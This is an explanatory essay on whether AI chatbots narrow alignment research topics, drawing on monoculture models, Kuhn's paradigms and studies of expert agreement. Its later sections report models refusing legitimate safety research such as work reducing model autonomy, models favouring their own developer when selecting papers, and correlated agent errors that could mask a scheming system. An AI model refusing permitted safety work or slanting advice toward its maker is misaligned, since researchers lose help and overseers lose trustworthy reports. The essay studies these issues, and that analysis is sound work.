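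*The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (Thoma, 2014) uses a different landscape model, in which a mix of explorers and people who follow up their discoveries does help, but only if scientists can change topics easily enough and know enough about work unlike their own. The benefit grows as they become more flexible and better informed. Chatbots could help with both, for example by explaining an unfamiliar field, so their effect in this model might be positive even if they also make some ideas more common.

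The best mix of researchers can also depend on a community's goals. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018), Devezer, Nardin and colleagues simulated scientists searching for the true statistical model behind their data. Some made small changes to the current consensus, while others ignored it and proposed models at random. Having scientists who proposed models at random helped the community find the true model sooner, but a varied population did best across several goals, including keeping the true model once someone had found it.

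We can't tell from these simulations how many explorers a real field needs, because the benefit of copying depends on the landscape, and researchers rarely know which kind they are on. Alexander and colleagues replaced the two smooth hills with a random landscape and found that scientists who copied one another's improvements eventually did no better or worse than those who didn't. On a landscape with more regular structure, copying made progress roughly two to five times as fast.

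### A better adviser that leaves everyone worse off

Chatbots can do harm even if their advice is better than researchers' own judgment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* shows how this can happen, using a model of hiring. Two firms hire in random order, each choosing its favourite remaining candidate. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm and the first firm hires the top candidate, the second gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. Its own evaluator might have spotted a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low.

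Suppose that only one of many research directions is any good, and that two researchers choose in random order, with the second unable to take the first's choice. Judging independently, each would pick the good direction 40% of the time, while a chatbot's top suggestion is right 60% of the time. To keep the numbers simple, assume that its second suggestion is never right. The table shows a researcher's chance of getting the good direction.

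| | The other follows the chatbot | The other uses their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the chatbot | 30% | 48% |
| Use own judgment | 28% | 32% |

Each person does better by following the chatbot, whatever the other does. But if both follow it, each has a 30% chance, compared with 32% if neither does. The pair would do best if only one followed it, since someone would then find the good direction 76% of the time.

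Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, given two conditions. The first is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in either one is better on average than its second choice. The second is that a firm does better when the rival that hires before it is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any human evaluator there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people without it.

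The theorem doesn't mean that accurate algorithms usually do harm. In the example, both researchers follow the chatbot and end up worse off only if its accuracy is between about 57% and 64%. If it is right 70% of the time, each has a 35% chance when both follow it, which is better than if neither did. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a closely related hiring model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad". Even so, if one of the two researchers ignored the 70% chatbot, the chance that at least one of them finds the good direction would rise from 70% to 82%.

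### Search and judgment

Independent opinions help a group both to search and to judge, but for different reasons. A search can succeed despite many failures, because only one person has to find something good. To judge something, such as whether a result is sound, the group has to combine its members' opinions into one answer, so it needs their errors to cancel out.

Errors cancel much less if people tend to make the same ones. Suppose that n equally reliable people assess a research direction, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. Their average is then as informative as the average of

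n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent assessments. With a hundred people and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to 100/10.9, or about nine. Adding more people hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/r, which is ten in this case. If each person's rating is typically off by 2 points, the average of a hundred independent ratings would be off by about 0.2 points, and the average of these correlated ratings by about 0.66.

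A shared adviser can make up for this by being accurate. If a chatbot's ratings were typically off by 0.5 points, everyone would do better to adopt its rating than to average the hundred correlated ones. So a whole field can reasonably rely on one very good source for judgments. But when the field is searching, even an excellent source leaves the alternatives unexplored if it sends everyone in the same direction.

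Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar distinction and are less worried about monoculture than Raghavan's earlier paper might suggest. They agree that several different algorithms provide more information and explore more than a single algorithm of the same quality. But they argue that one algorithm that combined them all could do at least as well, and often better, though they are unsure whether this is practical. Besides combining many viewpoints, a chatbot that suggests research directions would also have to give different people different answers, including some that it rates below its top answer.

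## What a preparadigmatic field is and whether alignment is one

The scientists in Zollman's and Kitcher's models may disagree about which approach will work, but they all agree on what counts as success, such as a patient's recovery or the discovery of a molecule's structure. In a preparadigmatic field, researchers also disagree about what counts as success.

The term comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm, among other things, supplies puzzles for scientists to solve. According to Kuhn, a paradigm begins with an achievement, such as Newton's *Principia*, that wins people over from rival schools but leaves them plenty to do. Later researchers learn from it which problems are worth solving, how to attack them and what a good solution looks like. A preparadigmatic field has no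 achievement that everyone accepts as a model in this way.

A field can be young, divided or short of results without being preparadigmatic. CRISPR gene editing was a few years old in 2015, but its researchers already had the methods and standards of molecular biology. Physicists still argue about what quantum mechanics means, but they use the same equations. Searches for dark matter particles have found nothing for decades, but the people running them largely agree on what a detection would look like.

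### Electricity before Franklin

A preparadigmatic field can also be old and full of results. One of Kuhn's main examples is the study of electricity in the first half of the 18th century, when it was already more than a hundred years old. *Progress in Electricity from Gilbert and Von Guericke to Franklin* describes how Francis Hauksbee made an airless glass cylinder glow by holding it near a spinning one. Another experimenter, Stephen Gray, sent electricity along hundreds of feet of thread.

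Early electrical researchers disagreed about which effects were basic. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others thought both were fundamental, and a third group pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors. Each group could explain its favourite experiments but had trouble with some of the others.

The Leyden jar, a device from the 1740s that stores electricity, helped change this. Benjamin Franklin's theory was that a charged jar has a surplus of a single fluid on one side of the glass and a shortage on the other, and Kuhn thought this explanation was the best argument for the theory. Researchers who accepted it could stop debating the basics and do more detailed experiments. The history may have been messier, since *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) notes that historians' understanding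 of the period has changed significantly since Kuhn wrote.

### Whether alignment has a paradigm

The alignment researcher John Wentworth once advised newcomers to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, or basic ways of looking at the problem, because researchers in the field don't share one. He expected such discussion to spread ideas and eventually produce a paradigm.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this misreads Kuhn. He argues that a paradigm wins because it solves problems that rival camps already consider important, not because everyone talks until they reach an average of their views. He recommends finding out which problems the other camps care about and solving those with one's own approach. Franklin's theory supports this view, since it gained ground by explaining the Leyden jar, which everyone wanted explained. But a solution impresses only people who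 understand it, so a researcher with an unusual approach may still need to explain it at length.

It's not obvious what alignment's Leyden jar would be. Emergent misalignment may be the closest recent candidate, because it surprised people and quickly attracted researchers. But someone could explain it completely and still not know how to align a system much more capable than its overseers.

By December 2024, Wentworth had largely given up on the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he called the hope that it would become paradigmatic "basically dead". He thought some paradigms had formed, but around easy problems rather than important ones. He compared most researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

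His main explanation is selection. Suppose one newcomer spends a few months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and switches topics. Another newcomer works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. He gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on problems where progress is easy to see. A commenter on the post pointed out that funders can't easily tell good work from bad if its value stays unclear for years.

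The selection story is plausible, but Wentworth acknowledges that selection would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. He assumes they mostly aren't. A later reviewer of his post replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization, and that he was wrong about the technical background of participants in MATS, a large fellowship programme. If Wentworth is right about selection, the field could converge without acquiring a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, because nobody would have produced a solution that won over the rival camps.

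Some parts of alignment may be closer to having a paradigm than the field as a whole. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience. Researchers in both fields look for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and disable parts of a network to see what changes. They also accept similar findings as contributions. For example, neuroscientists reported a neuron in a human brain that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and interpretability researchers later reported one in an artificial network that responded to Donald Trump.

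Sharkey describes two "waves" of research within this paradigm. The first ran into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the second, from about 2022, researchers used sparse dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. By 2025 he thought this approach was in crisis too, partly because nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. He suggests that a method from his own team might resolve the crisis, but says it isn't ready yet.

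This is a good argument that interpretability did not start from nothing, but weaker evidence that its researchers now agree on standards. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the many meanings of "mechanistic" to a deep divide within the interpretability community. Sharkey also concedes that interpretability could reasonably count as preparadigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning instead of neuroscience.

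### How far experienced researchers agree

If alignment researchers had common standards, they should often agree on which of two projects is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this with ten safety researchers who had six months to four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. Random choices would match about 50% of the time.

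| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. The 68% comes from the 65 comparisons, out of 353 made after discussion, in which the researcher felt strongly confident. With so few comparisons, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way, so the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance.

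Low agreement doesn't mean that the researchers have no judgment. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 53% corresponds to an *a* of about 62%, and agreement of 68% to an *a* of 80%.

The reasons for disagreement are more informative about paradigms than the percentages. Baig and colleagues used the model Claude Fable 5 to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. One would expect both kinds of disagreement in a field without a paradigm. But in 17% one person had misread the proposal, and in 6% both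 found it confusing, which could happen in any field.

The experiment may understate how much researchers agree, because models wrote all the proposals, which had already passed several rounds of filtering. Choosing between three similar answers to one question is hard, and researchers might agree more about human proposals that vary widely in quality. When the first researcher's scores differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, though there were fewer than twenty such pairs. Reviewers in established fields often disagree as well, and nobody has run the same test in a field such as chemistry.

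The study may also overstate agreement across alignment as a whole, because all ten researchers do empirical work and the proposals grew out of projects in three areas of empirical safety research. A theorist who thinks the important problems are mathematical might have given every proposal a 1. So the study is decent evidence that researchers in one camp often disagree about which projects are worthwhile, but it doesn't measure how much the camps disagree with each other.

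Baig and colleagues also tested whether models can predict the experts' choices, using 92 pairs for which one researcher had a strong and clear preference. They estimate that other researchers would share that preference 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. One reason is that the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question. A researcher who asks one of these models for ten ideas and then asks it to pick the best would therefore get a much less useful second opinion than an experienced colleague could give.

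### What alignment researchers work on

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* divides the field into about 70 agendas. An agenda can be work with similar methods or similar aims, or just the work of a group of people who collaborate. The review's pages on *Black-box safety*, *White-box safety*, *Evals* (2025) and *Theory* cover 60 of the agendas. An output can appear under more than one agenda.

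| Branch | Agendas | Listed outputs | Largest agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling models without looking inside them | 25 | 222 | Control: getting useful work from models that may be hostile (22) |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | Sparse coding (44) |
| Evaluations | 12 | 183 | Red-teaming: attacking models to find faults (57) |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Three agendas with 10 each |

The outputs in these four branches are spread quite evenly across agendas, with an effective number of about 45 out of 60. Much of that evenness comes from how the reviewers defined the categories, since they split and merged agendas as they worked. They also changed the top-level division from "control" and "understanding" in 2024 to "black-box" and "white-box" in 2025.

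Alignment research looks more concentrated at machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences since 2019 and found 2,328 on safety. Interpretability and alignment training made up 48% of these, and the effective number of subdomains was 8 out of 17. But a lot of alignment research doesn't appear at these conferences. Only nine of the safety papers were about control, while the review lists 22 outputs on control from a single year.

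Researchers with different methods may still be working on the same problems. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to 13 core problems from one influential view of the field. Three of these problems account for 79 of the 128 matches: goals that generalize badly to new situations, superintelligent systems that fool their supervisors, and values that are hard to specify. No agenda addresses the problem that a plan sufficient for safety might be too complex for people to check. This partly fits Wentworth's complaint, but preventing systems from fooling their supervisors is not an easy problem, even if some people work on easy versions of it.

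Alignment fits Kuhn's description fairly well, though interpretability is a partial exception. Many alignment researchers recognize some of the same problems, but they have no solution that all the rival camps accept as a model for further work.

### What steers the field besides chatbots

Newcomers to alignment don't choose from everything on these lists. Laboratories publish their own agendas, such as Google DeepMind's plan for technical safety and Anthropic's list of recommended research directions. They also employ many of the people who work on alignment. The annual review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in the companies' post-training teams, work on improving models' behaviour incrementally.

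Fellowships may have even more influence on people's first projects. In the conference data, the MATS fellowship led 48 safety papers, more than any other organization. Participants in another fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program, hear pitches from researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute for projects that one or two people can do in four months. Proposals must pass a selection round before participants hear them. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two model-written proposals in such a round. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Chatbots' ideas could therefore reach, through a fellowship, newcomers who never asked a chatbot.

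Funding is more concentrated than topics are. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten. But its influence is limited, because most of the growth in safety papers comes from researchers with no visible link to the safety organizations and funders the study tracked. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

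A single team's decision can also change what many researchers work on. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised sparse autoencoders, the main tool of Sharkey's second wave, after disappointing results. Some of its members then argued for applying lightweight tools to concrete safety problems instead of fully reverse-engineering a model, an approach described in Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025). Jack Lindsey later announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was making a similar change, towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that when interpretability has to compete with simpler methods on practical tasks, work that scores well survives even if it explains little.

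Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved in the same direction within about two years, for reasons they stated publicly. If smaller groups follow them, interpretability papers will probably become more alike, whether or not researchers ask AI models what to work on.

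## Whether convergence would help or harm alignment research

If alignment researchers do converge, some people will think the field is finally settling on the right problems, and others will think researchers stopped looking for better ones too soon. Each view rests on several premises, most of which are partly true.

### The case for harm

Nobody knows which research direction will lead to AI systems that people can trust. Even experienced safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only about as often as they would have by chance. If researchers can't rank the options, the field gains little by putting most of its people on a few of them, and it may abandon the one that works.

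But researchers know some obstacles that any solution must overcome, such as the possibility that a capable system behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching. Most ideas chosen for their novelty would fail on such obstacles, and reviewers rated models' more unusual proposals well below unusual human papers. Not knowing which direction will work is therefore a reason to spread people over those that could overcome the known obstacles, and there may be few of them.

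Another premise is that models are better at developing documented approaches than at proposing undocumented ones. In Tang and Yang's comparison, the models often proposed a new method but seldom a new research question. If nobody has written about the direction that works, researchers who take their questions from models will probably find it late, if at all. The AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a partial counterexample. The missing direction may also be one that is already in the literature but has been ignored. A model could then help someone find it if they ask for more than the obvious suggestions.

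Fields can often return to a direction they missed, so the case for harm also assumes that alignment may not have time to do so. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of the aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. They had been wrong for decades, but the mistake did little damage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment "lacks the safe feedback loops" needed for this kind of correction, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error in its safety research.

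On the other hand, AI may help researchers catch up on a neglected direction much faster. Anthropic's nine directed agents made rapid progress in five days, but catching up would take longer on problems without a score to guide the work. Someone would also have to notice that the direction had been neglected.

### Agreement that is worth less than it seems

Researchers who consult the same AI model may share its blind spots, so their agreement could be misleading. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan for AI agents to gradually take over alignment research. People, and later the agents, combine the results into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents are honest and each paper is sound. Agents with the same weights, training data and training process will tend to make the same mistakes,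 so anyone who treats their papers as independent will count some of the evidence several times.

Their example is ten papers that each give some evidence that the next system is not scheming, but that might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the probability that the system is scheming starts at 50%. Each paper is certain to look reassuring if the system isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of looking reassuring if it is. Ten reassuring papers would lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1% if they were independent. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers look reassuring either way. They would then lower the probability only to about 9%, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

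This argument is about agents that carry out the research, whereas people who brainstorm with a chatbot may still run the experiments and interpret the results themselves. But Bowkis and colleagues also list shared assumptions, methods and concepts as a source of correlated errors, and a chatbot could spread all of these. If ten teams at ten universities took their framework from the same model, they would still look independent, and readers of their papers would have no way of knowing about the shared source.

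Human researchers also share assumptions, which they pick up from the same supervisors and papers. To show that models make the problem worse, we would need to compare them with human researchers, which existing measurements don't do well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By the earlier formula for correlated assessments, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Some of this overlap must come from items that are hard for everyone, including people.

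Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three older models' forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that they act as a single oracle with some noise. That conclusion is too strong. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are independent. If half the events happen and two people independently pick random probabilities between 0 and 100%, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75. That isn't the right baseline for the models, which were much better than random guessers, but 0.77 is still weak evidence of shared blind spots.

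### Advisers with interests of their own

Alignment researchers have a special reason to be careful with advice from chatbots, because companies with their own research agendas make the models and the field studies those same models. A model might favour its maker's approach to safety, or avoid suggesting research that would constrain systems like itself. There is some evidence of related biases, but no direct test of either possibility.

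*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. It measured how much more favourably models treated stories about their own maker, on a scale where 0 is no bias and 1 is the largest possible bias in the maker's favour. The bias was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. The study found no such bias for Google, Meta or Alibaba. For all four companies with a bias, the newest model was the least biased, though newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

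An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) is closer to research advice because the model chooses which papers to cite. A user with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. One relevant paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as a somewhat stronger reason to leave when the offer came from Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's leaned slightly against Google.

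So a model can select and describe research in its maker's favour, and the user may not notice. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but most other models almost never did. Betley and colleagues note that the biases they found are often small. A model that prefers Anthropic as an employer also may not prefer its research agenda. A simple test would be to describe the same agenda under different companies' names and see whether models rate it differently.

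Models sometimes openly refuse to help with safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy. If a model refuses, researchers can ask another one. They would be much less likely to notice if a model left such projects out of a list of ideas. The study did not test for such omissions, and both models are now outdated.

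If each model favours its own developer's research agenda, the field might become more varied, because models from different companies would steer their users towards different agendas. A bias that all the models share would do more to narrow the field. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models tend to recommend AI when people ask what to invest in, what to study or what kind of company to start. In alignment research, the same bias could lead models to favour plans that rely on AI to supervise AI, but nobody seems to have checked.

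### The case for help

A field that covers many topics may have too few people on each problem to solve it. If a hundred researchers were spread evenly over the roughly 70 agendas in the annual review, 40 agendas would have one person each and 30 would have two. Researchers would be unlikely to repeat a colleague's experiment, and few would know enough about a topic to criticize a paper on it. With fewer topics, they could check one another's results and compare different methods on the same problem.

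But to benefit from critical mass, researchers need to know who else is working on the problem. Those who converge because of a chatbot don't necessarily work together, and two teams given the same suggestion may not discover the overlap until both have published. Their results would still serve as a check on each other, but a weaker one if the chatbot also suggested the experimental design, since both experiments could have the same flaw.

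Convergence can also be a sign that people are right. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano were all working on basically the same problem of what abstractions are and where human concepts come from. He called this "convergent evolution" because the three had come from very different directions, in his case problems in biology and economics. He thought people tend to reach similar views the longer they stay in the field, because it takes time to see where the main difficulties lie.

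Agreement among researchers can be strong evidence that a research direction is good if they chose it independently. Suppose each of three researchers has a 40% chance of picking the best of ten directions, and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If they choose independently and all pick the same direction, it has a 96% chance of being the best. If all three follow a chatbot that is right 40% of the time, the chance is only 40%.

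The theorists' convergence falls somewhere between these cases. Wentworth acknowledged in the same interview that he had not reached his general outlook "completely independently", since he had followed the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization, for years and had attended its summer programme. He argued that many other people had the same exposure without reaching similar views. That is reasonable, but if hundreds of people read the same essays, a few will probably end up with similar ideas by chance, and those are the ones people notice. By 2024, the agreement also had not produced the paradigm he was hoping for.

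Models might help newcomers more than established researchers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) described alignment as a hard field for young researchers to enter because people shared ideas quickly and in many places. Wentworth said in the interview that many people wanted to do independent research but didn't know where to start, and that the field needed people to explain researchers' ideas more clearly. Chatbots can now do much of this. They can also explain ideas from distant subjects, such as the biology and economics that Wentworth drew on, to someone who has studied only computer science.

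Whether newcomers' use of chatbots broadens the field depends on where they would otherwise get their ideas. Someone whose only contacts are in one fellowship or university group will probably hear about more directions from a chatbot. But if the chatbot gives every newcomer the same overview, different groups will become somewhat more alike. Newcomers could ask the chatbot to explain many agendas and the best objections to each, without asking it to pick one. This would keep most of the benefit with less risk of convergence.

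### The case for a small effect

Chatbots' suggestions may also matter very little if funders and AI companies determine what most people work on. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to build human-level AI but needs a safety strategy. One expert's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while another's could, with some effort, be used to justify racing. The company adopts the second theory, and a version that favors racing even more spreads among its staff. Wentworth offers no data, and his post is openly one-sided, but even a critical reviewer agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

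Spiro's study provides some evidence that experts don't simply adopt models' opinions. It used 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release. After adjusting for the true outcomes, Spiro estimated that the site's combined forecast moved about 0.2 percentage points towards the models' forecasts for every 10 points between them (confidence interval −0.3 to 0.7). But the comparison ended in early 2023, when few forecasters can have relied on chatbots, and Spiro puts the chance of detecting an effect of this size at only 23%. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to follow them than a newcomer to alignment would.

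Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, people's forecasts on five broad subjects already had a similar pattern of errors to the models' (a correlation of 0.87). Five subjects are too few to be confident in this result. If the pattern holds more generally, though, a model may mostly repeat biases the field already has, and researchers who don't use it will have many of the same blind spots.

Even a small average effect could do harm if it is concentrated among the people who supply most of a field's variety. Suppose companies and funders decide what 70 of a hundred researchers work on. The other 30 each pick one of 20 neglected directions at random, which on average covers about 16 of them. If half of these 30 instead take a popular topic suggested by a chatbot, the number covered drops to about 11. So when 15% of the field switches topics, about a quarter of the neglected directions lose all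 their researchers.

### Two scenarios

Which case is right depends on how much time the field has, what resources it takes to test a direction, how good the models' judgment is, and whether researchers can change course. Suppose, for example, that a hundred researchers have ten possible directions, exactly one of which will work. The one a chatbot recommends has a 30% chance of being right, and the other nine split the remaining 70% equally. Each direction needs at least 20 people.

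In one scenario, the field has ten years, and finding out whether a direction works takes 100 person-years of effort. If all 100 researchers follow the chatbot, they can test the direction it recommends in one year and then move on to the next. They find the right one after 4.5 years on average. If they split into five groups of 20, each test takes five years, and they find the right direction after 6.9 years on average. Convergence helps here because more people make each test faster and nobody keeps working on a direction that has failed.

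In the other scenario, the field has only four years, and each test takes three years however many people work on it. For example, researchers might have to wait for a new generation of AI systems to see whether a method still works. If everyone follows the chatbot, the chance of success is 30%. If five groups divide the favourite and four other directions among themselves, the chance is 61%.

| | Everyone starts with the favourite | Five groups |
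|---|---|---|
| Ten years, and more people make tests faster | Success after 4.5 years on average | Success after 6.9 years on average |
| Four years, and tests take three years regardless | 30% chance of success | 61% chance of success |

If the chatbot judges proposals better, the chance of success in the second scenario rises, but convergence never becomes the better choice, because one of the five groups is already testing the chatbot's favourite. In the first scenario, good judgment makes convergence even more attractive. But the models that Baig and colleagues tested were poor judges of safety proposals. Better models may also be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. As models improve, their advice will become more worth following, but a second company's model may be a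 less useful check on it.

The advantage in the first scenario disappears if researchers can't leave the favourite after it fails, perhaps because their funding and careers depend on it. The chance of success is then 30% no matter how many years they have. Someone also has to notice that the field has become too narrow. Bowkis and colleagues list this among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and agents that learn from human feedback could inherit the flaw.

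Misleading tests are another problem for a field that tries one direction at a time. Suppose that in the first scenario each direction that doesn't work has a 10% chance of appearing to work. A field that stops at the first apparent success would settle on a false solution 27% of the time. With five groups, the first apparent successes would all be false about 16% of the time. Otherwise, the right solution would be among them, though researchers might still have to identify it.

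Different parts of alignment resemble different scenarios. Researchers can often find out within weeks whether an interpretability tool catches more bad behaviour in current models, and drop it if it doesn't. Convergence on such questions is probably harmless and may speed up the work. The second scenario is closer to the question of whether a method will still work on systems much more capable than their overseers, because nobody can run the decisive test before such systems exist. For questions like this, it is safer to keep several directions going, even if every chatbot recommends the same one.
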